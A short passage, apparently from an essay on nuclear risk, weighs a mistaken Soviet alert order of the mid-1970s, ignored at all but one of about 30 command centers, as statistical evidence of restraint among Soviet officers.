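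A false alarm that reached many people would be better evidence, because the outcome would depend less on one person's character or one lucky detail. The closest case on record is the mistaken Soviet alert order of the mid-1970s, which staff ignored at all but one of about 30 command centers. That is a failure rate of about 3 percent, although at 95 percent confidence the underlying rate could be as high as 15 percent. This is good evidence that restraint was common among Soviet officers, but the order was only to raise the alert, and the officers who received it were not in the middle of a crisis.
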